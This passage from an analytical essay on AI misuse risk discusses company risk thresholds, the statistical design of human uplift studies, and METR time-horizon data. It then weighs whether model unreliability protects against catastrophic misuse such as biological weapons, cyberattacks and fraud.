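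Requiring reliability would prevent one impressive conversation from triggering a threshold, but it could be too strict. A model that helped one novice in a hundred to succeed would be unreliable by ordinary standards, yet if a thousand novices tried, ten would succeed. For harms this severe, it is better to estimate how many people would succeed, which depends on how many try as well as on the model. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold from expected harm and concluded that there is too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

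They made more progress on cyberattacks, though they assumed many values. They quote the companies' wording. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or find and exploit important software flaws automatically. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, but it still tests for these abilities and applies safeguards to them.

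OpenAI's wording suits a task that doesn't tolerate errors because it refers to the whole operation, but it doesn't specify a success rate. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, a model that finished one run in ten and a model that finished every run both automated an entire operation, but the second would be far more useful to an attacker with only one try. Mowshowitz similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score on its biology tests would have triggered the higher threshold.

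Persuasion and fraud play a small part in these frameworks. Anterola and colleagues name cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research as the risks that the main companies track. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, choosing to handle it through rules on how people may use its models. Anthropic tests whether Claude helps with influence campaigns, but its system card covers this separately from the catastrophic risks. Anthropic also investigates fraud and influence operations among its users.

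The definition of a catastrophe helps explain this. California's law on frontier AI applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A misuse that tolerates errors can do as much damage in total without any single incident that large. The FBI's 2025 count included nearly $1 billion in AI-related losses, spread over thousands of complaints.

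Treating fraud and biological attacks differently is defensible. A company can watch for fraud after release and ban the people responsible, but it can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether its model helps with one. However, monitoring works only while the company controls the model. Once anyone can download it, nobody can ban its users, and a test before release is the last chance to measure how much cheaper the model makes fraud.

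### Better studies and what they would cost

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that every uplift study compare three conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and AI alone. Comparing the last two would show whether users improve on the model's results or make them worse, as the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often did.

Their main measure is the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, that could easily be a false alarm. Suppose 5% of people can do a task whether or not they have AI, and the study has ten people per group. There is a 24% chance that nobody succeeds in the group without AI and somebody does in the group with it, which would make the measured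 uplift infinite even though the model didn't help.

They would accept some false alarms because they consider overlooking a dangerous model the worse mistake. They therefore object to relying on strict statistical corrections, which can hide real risks when a study makes many comparisons, and would report results with and without them. Amazon used one of these corrections, so its finding of no material uplift for three weapon types means that the evidence didn't pass a demanding test, and smaller gains remain possible.

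They also want researchers to stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. An equivalence test is better because it checks whether the data rule out an effect larger than a stated limit. The choice of limit matters. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The Active Site trial ruled out an improvement that large in completing its core tasks, but not a doubling.

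Studies need many more participants to rule out smaller effects. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, the usual formula for comparing two rates shows that a study needs about 60 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 per group to detect a doubling. In total, detecting a doubling would take around seven times as many people as Active Site had in its laboratory.

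Studies of written plans are cheaper per person but need many experts. Amazon invited over 7,000 people to find 527 participants, and each plan needed four to six expert ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could grade the plans first and humans could check the grades. This would need care because confident language misled the AI judges in Advani's study.

Researchers must also choose harmless tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well a stand-in task predicts results on other, similar tasks, and suggest as an example threshold that it explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results. A task that met this threshold could still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody could check how well it predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

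The most serious practical objection to large trials is that they are slow. Vaccaro and colleagues note that models now improve from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new model halfway through their study. A company that waited for a full trial before each release would release very little, but if it relied on the last trial instead, its evidence would be about an older model.

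Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to forecast how uplift rises with scores on cheap automated tests, then running a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crosses a limit. This only works if automated scores can still rise, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview already reaches the top of many of the company's most objective tests. The forecasts should work better for misuses that tolerate errors, where results improve roughly in line with quality. In a long chain of steps, success can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise steeply, so a forecast fitted to the flat part would miss the rise.

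A slow trial can remain useful after its models are out of date if it records where people failed. The reanalysis of the Active Site notebooks traced many failures to one choice that participants could have corrected on paper. Researchers can test a new model on a choice like that in days. If the model gives good advice about it, they have a specific reason to pay for another full trial.

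## Does unreliability protect against serious misuse?

Nobody can run a trial of a real catastrophe, so judgments about the worst misuses rest partly on argument. One reassuring argument is that AI models make too many mistakes to be much help with them. OpenAI's researchers made a cautious version of it about GPT-3 in 2020. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. The gravest harms require a long chain of steps.
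2. AI models make mistakes often enough to break such a chain.
3. People who need a model's help can't catch its mistakes.
4. Few people attempt these harms, so there are few chances for someone to get lucky.
5. Models will stay this unreliable for long enough to matter.

Different people have made most of these claims, often for other purposes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the claims about long chains and uncaught mistakes when discussing biological weapons. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less reliable at real work, and improving more slowly, than influential forecasts imply, but he is disputing predictions of imminent superintelligence, not writing about misuse. The claim that few people try rests on how rare known biological attacks have been.

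The argument is a chain, because it fails if any of its five premises is false. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true.

### Do the gravest harms need a long chain?

The claim that unreliability protects against serious misuse fits biological weapons best, because they take many steps to make. Other grave harms take very few. A false rumour can set off a riot, and the Morris worm did most of its damage because of its author's mistake. Small harms can also add up, as the FBI's fraud figures show. And a long series of steps isn't always likely to fail, as GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy shows.

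The relevant length of a task is the length of the work that can't be split up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. A truly long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. By this standard, writing a million spam emails is a very short task done a million times. A project with many stages also becomes less demanding if someone can check each stage before the next begins, as Rembrandt did with his assistants' canvases.

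An unreliable model can still help an attacker who needs it for only one step. Suppose a team of clockmakers gets each of the first nineteen steps right 99% of the time, but the twentieth only 10% of the time. They finish 8% of their clocks. If a model does the last step for them and gets it right 70% of the time, they finish 58%. A model with that success rate on every step would almost never finish a clock by itself, but it makes this team seven times as successful.

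### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR's *time horizons* are the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%. Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people, and the agent is usually much faster.

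Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5.

Horizons have since become much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% standard.

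Estimating what such a model could do more reliably depends on how its chance of success changes with task length. Under the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The ratio was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord thought was within the margin of error, but only 18% for GPT-5.

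Hamilton's analysis, which changed Ord's mind, used a more flexible curve. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* on this curve is

0.5^((*t* / *T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model Hamilton tested and mostly close to 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The table applies both versions to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

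| Chance of success required | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if *k* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a week may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. This supports the claim that errors cause long chains of steps to fail, at least for an attacker who needs nearly every attempt to succeed.

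The same change in the curve has the opposite effect for an attacker who would settle for an occasional success. On a 400-hour task, ten times the 50% horizon, the constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, while a *k* of 0.6 gives about 6%. Ten people working independently would have almost an even chance that at least one succeeds, compared with about 1% under the constant rate.

We can't tell from the data which figure is closer. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but METR's gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

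If the failure rate falls only because the tasks are mixed, as Zhao showed is possible, the 6% is an average over tasks that tolerate errors and often succeed and tasks that don't tolerate errors and almost never succeed. A dangerous project might well be of the second kind.

Real work is harder for models than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam compares METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

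Part of this gap may exist because some of the jobs were impossible, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. If more than a fifth of the jobs were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any job length. But even a gap a tenth as large would matter to someone planning a long project.

Reliability also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of Naam's sources, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running finished models. A single error rate for AI would hide these differences, and none of these figures comes from a case of misuse.

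### Partly trained users and models that check themselves

The Active Site trial is good evidence that novices miss a model's mistakes. But not all attackers are novices, and those with some training may matter out of proportion to their number. Suppose people try to build the twenty-step clock with a model that gets each step right 70% of the time, and they can redo any step they notice is wrong.

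| Builders | Number | Errors they notice | Expected working clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | None | 0.8 |
| Partly trained | 100 | Half | 2.1 |
| Experts | 5 | Nine in ten | 2.2 |

Novices make up 90% of the builders but produce only 16% of the working clocks. So even if nearly everyone who tries can't catch errors, most of the successes could come from people who can. The numbers are invented, but partly trained people are common, as the count of American biology degrees showed.

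Models might also catch mistakes for users who can't. This works best when there is an outside test, such as running a program to see whether it crashes. Without one, the check depends on the model's judgment, which METR's November update gives some reason to distrust. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

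A model may also repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. Suppose it gets each of the twenty steps right 90% of the time, and a check catches nine errors in ten. If every error is a random slip, the clock works about 80% of the time, as before. If half of the errors come from a misconception that the model repeats during the check, the clock works about 32% of the time.

Self-checking still helps, because without it the clock works 12% of the time. A second model from another company might catch some of the misconceptions. The premise is therefore strongest when a novice relies on a model that has learned something false, in a field where the real test comes weeks later, and weak for software, where anyone can run the program and show the model the error message.

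### Why a few attempts may be enough

People protecting the public from fraud can accept some successful frauds, but even one successful catastrophic attack may be too many. If ten people a year each have an independent 1% chance of carrying out such an attack, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% in the first year and about 63% over a decade.

More people may attempt serious misuse as models become more reliable, since some would-be attackers presumably never start because they expect to fail. If better models double both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the expected number of successes quadruples. The number of attempts before capable models existed could therefore be a poor guide to the number afterward.

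A successful attacker is likely to be one of the more powerful ones, as in Sandberg and Nelson's risk model. Such attackers can hire people to catch an AI model's errors, so unreliability gives much less protection against them.

### When everyone gets the same wrong advice

These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but people who use the same model may receive the same mistake. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a hundred people gave it one of the tasks it always failed, they might all fail, even though its average success rate on tasks of that length was close to 50%.

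People who use different models may not be fully independent either. Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, argued in September 2026 that scientists' ideas become more alike over time when everyone uses the same or similar models. Bad ideas could spread in the same way, though Narayanan wasn't discussing misuse.

Shared mistakes reduce the chance of success for as long as they last. In the earlier example of a clock plan with a 50% chance of a fatal flaw, fifty people who each tried once would have only about a 44% chance of producing at least one working clock between them.

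But one correction can remove the flaw for everybody. If a new version of the model fixes the plan, that chance rises to 87%, even though none of the builders has learned anything. The developer may not know about this effect, because it could have corrected the mistake to help students or engineers. Newer models answer novices' laboratory questions better, which may be a change of this type.

Shared mistakes also make a record of failures less reassuring. After a thousand independent failures, we could be fairly confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about 0.3%. But if all thousand people had followed the same bad advice, we would learn mostly that the advice was bad, and little about what the same people could do with the next model.

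Attackers can get past a shared mistake without waiting for a model update by asking a different model, rewording the question or consulting a textbook. But they would first have to suspect the advice, and many of Active Site's participants were still making an unworkable choice in their last attempt.

### How long the protection might last

Recent forecasts of slow progress have often been wrong. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, a working week,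 is near her 40-hour threshold.

These estimates of long horizons are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added much longer tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. A systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, if true horizons were 2.3 times shorter than reported, newer models would reach the reported horizons in a little over four months.

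The same pace gives a rough idea of how soon models could do a week's work more reliably, if the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape.

| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | Wait if the failure rate is constant | Wait if *k* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |

If these figures are right, AI would not be able to complete a chain that requires 99% reliability over a week's work for about two or three years. An attacker who needs only 80% reliability would have a much shorter wait.

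However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth in horizons exaggerated progress. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this correction gives little reason to expect a slowdown now.

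Naam's data offer better support for the premise. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If misuse resembles messy real work more than a benchmark, the waits in the table are too short. But the data cover only a few months at one company, so they can't show how long the slow growth will last. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable figures.

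Two or three years might be enough time to improve the safeguards on a model, but it probably isn't enough to rebuild a country's public health system.

### Misuses that models can practise and misuses they can't

Models may improve quickly at some misuses and slowly at others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model by trial and error on maths and code because a computer can mark each answer. A computer can't mark a choice of research question in the same way, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. In their group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

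They don't apply the distinction to misuse, but it can be combined with error tolerance.

| | Success is quick and easy to check | Success is slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates many errors | Breaking into any weakly defended network | Flooding a country with propaganda to change opinion |
| Tolerates few errors | Breaking into one chosen network that nobody is watching | Making a biological weapon, or staying unnoticed in a closely watched network |

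Unreliability protects best against the misuses in the bottom right, where errors ruin the attempt and models have little chance to learn from them. The small improvement that Irregular found in evasion and the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's biology tests both fit this pattern.

The protection is disappearing fastest in the bottom left. An attacker who wanted a specific target couldn't switch to an easier one, which used to make that target safer. This matters less once a model can break into a well-defended network.

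The gap makes little difference to propaganda. A model can't practise changing opinion efficiently, because nobody can easily tell whether a campaign worked, but even mediocre text is good enough for propaganda.

In many misuses, some results are quick to check and others are slow or impossible to check. A fraudster can see at once whether the money arrived but may never learn why a victim backed out. Someone planning a biological attack could check a calculation in seconds but wait weeks to learn whether the laboratory work had succeeded. A task that is hard to check can also become easy to check when somebody finds a fast, reliable test for it.

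The gap may not last. Even Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of rapid automation, wrote in the September note that agents' weaknesses in open-ended research, including creativity and judgment, could possibly be overcome in the near future.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because people and organisations take time to change. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Some obstacles like these slow attackers too. A propagandist still has to find an audience, and a thief has to move the money without getting caught. But criminals don't wait for regulators' approval or care much about harming bystanders, so the pace of legitimate adoption could be a poor guide to the pace of misuse.

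They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society to rely on several defences, with resilience as the main one. On that view, an attacker's mistakes add at most temporary protection, and the defences have to work even when the attacker makes none.

### Should harms that are feasible now come first?

Propaganda, spam and fraud work with today's models, which is a reason for governments and companies to act on them soon. It doesn't show how much these harms matter compared with rarer, more severe ones, so even someone who accepts the reassuring argument can't conclude from this alone that governments and companies should concentrate on them. An invented example compares the two kinds of harm using the earlier formula for expected harm.

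| | Mass fraud | Catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 million | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Successes | 10,000 a year | One in 5,000 years |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $500 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $100 million |

The expected harm is the same, although fraud will do more damage in almost any year. A government that set its priorities by last year's losses would spend everything on fraud.

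A better model also increases the two harms by different amounts. Suppose the attack includes twenty steps that must all succeed, each fraud attempt depends on a single message, and the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If nothing else changes, the expected harm from fraud rises by about 6%, to $106 million, while the expected harm from the attack almost triples, to about $295 million. The harm that is less feasible today may therefore grow faster as models improve.

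The weakest part of this comparison is the 1 in 100,000 chance, which nobody can measure directly. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the attack's expected harm is only $10 million a year, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The fraud figures are incomplete too, but investigators can check them against thousands of complaints. It would be a mistake to dismiss the attack because its probability is uncertain, or to pick a frightening number and let it outweigh the harm to people who are losing their savings now.

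Measuring harm in money also leaves out some of what matters. A bank can sometimes refund a fraud victim, but nothing can restore the lives lost in an attack. Still, an average over 5,000 years is little comfort to the ten thousand people defrauded each year, who also have a claim to protection.

Priorities should depend on how much harm each measure would prevent, as well as on how much harm there is. If a bank spent $10 million a year on checks that stopped a fifth of the fraud, it would prevent $20 million in losses. Spending the same amount on preventing the attack would do equally well if it cut the chance of success by a fifth. The bank could see its losses fall within a year, but the people guarding against the attack would almost certainly see no attack whether or not their work made a difference.
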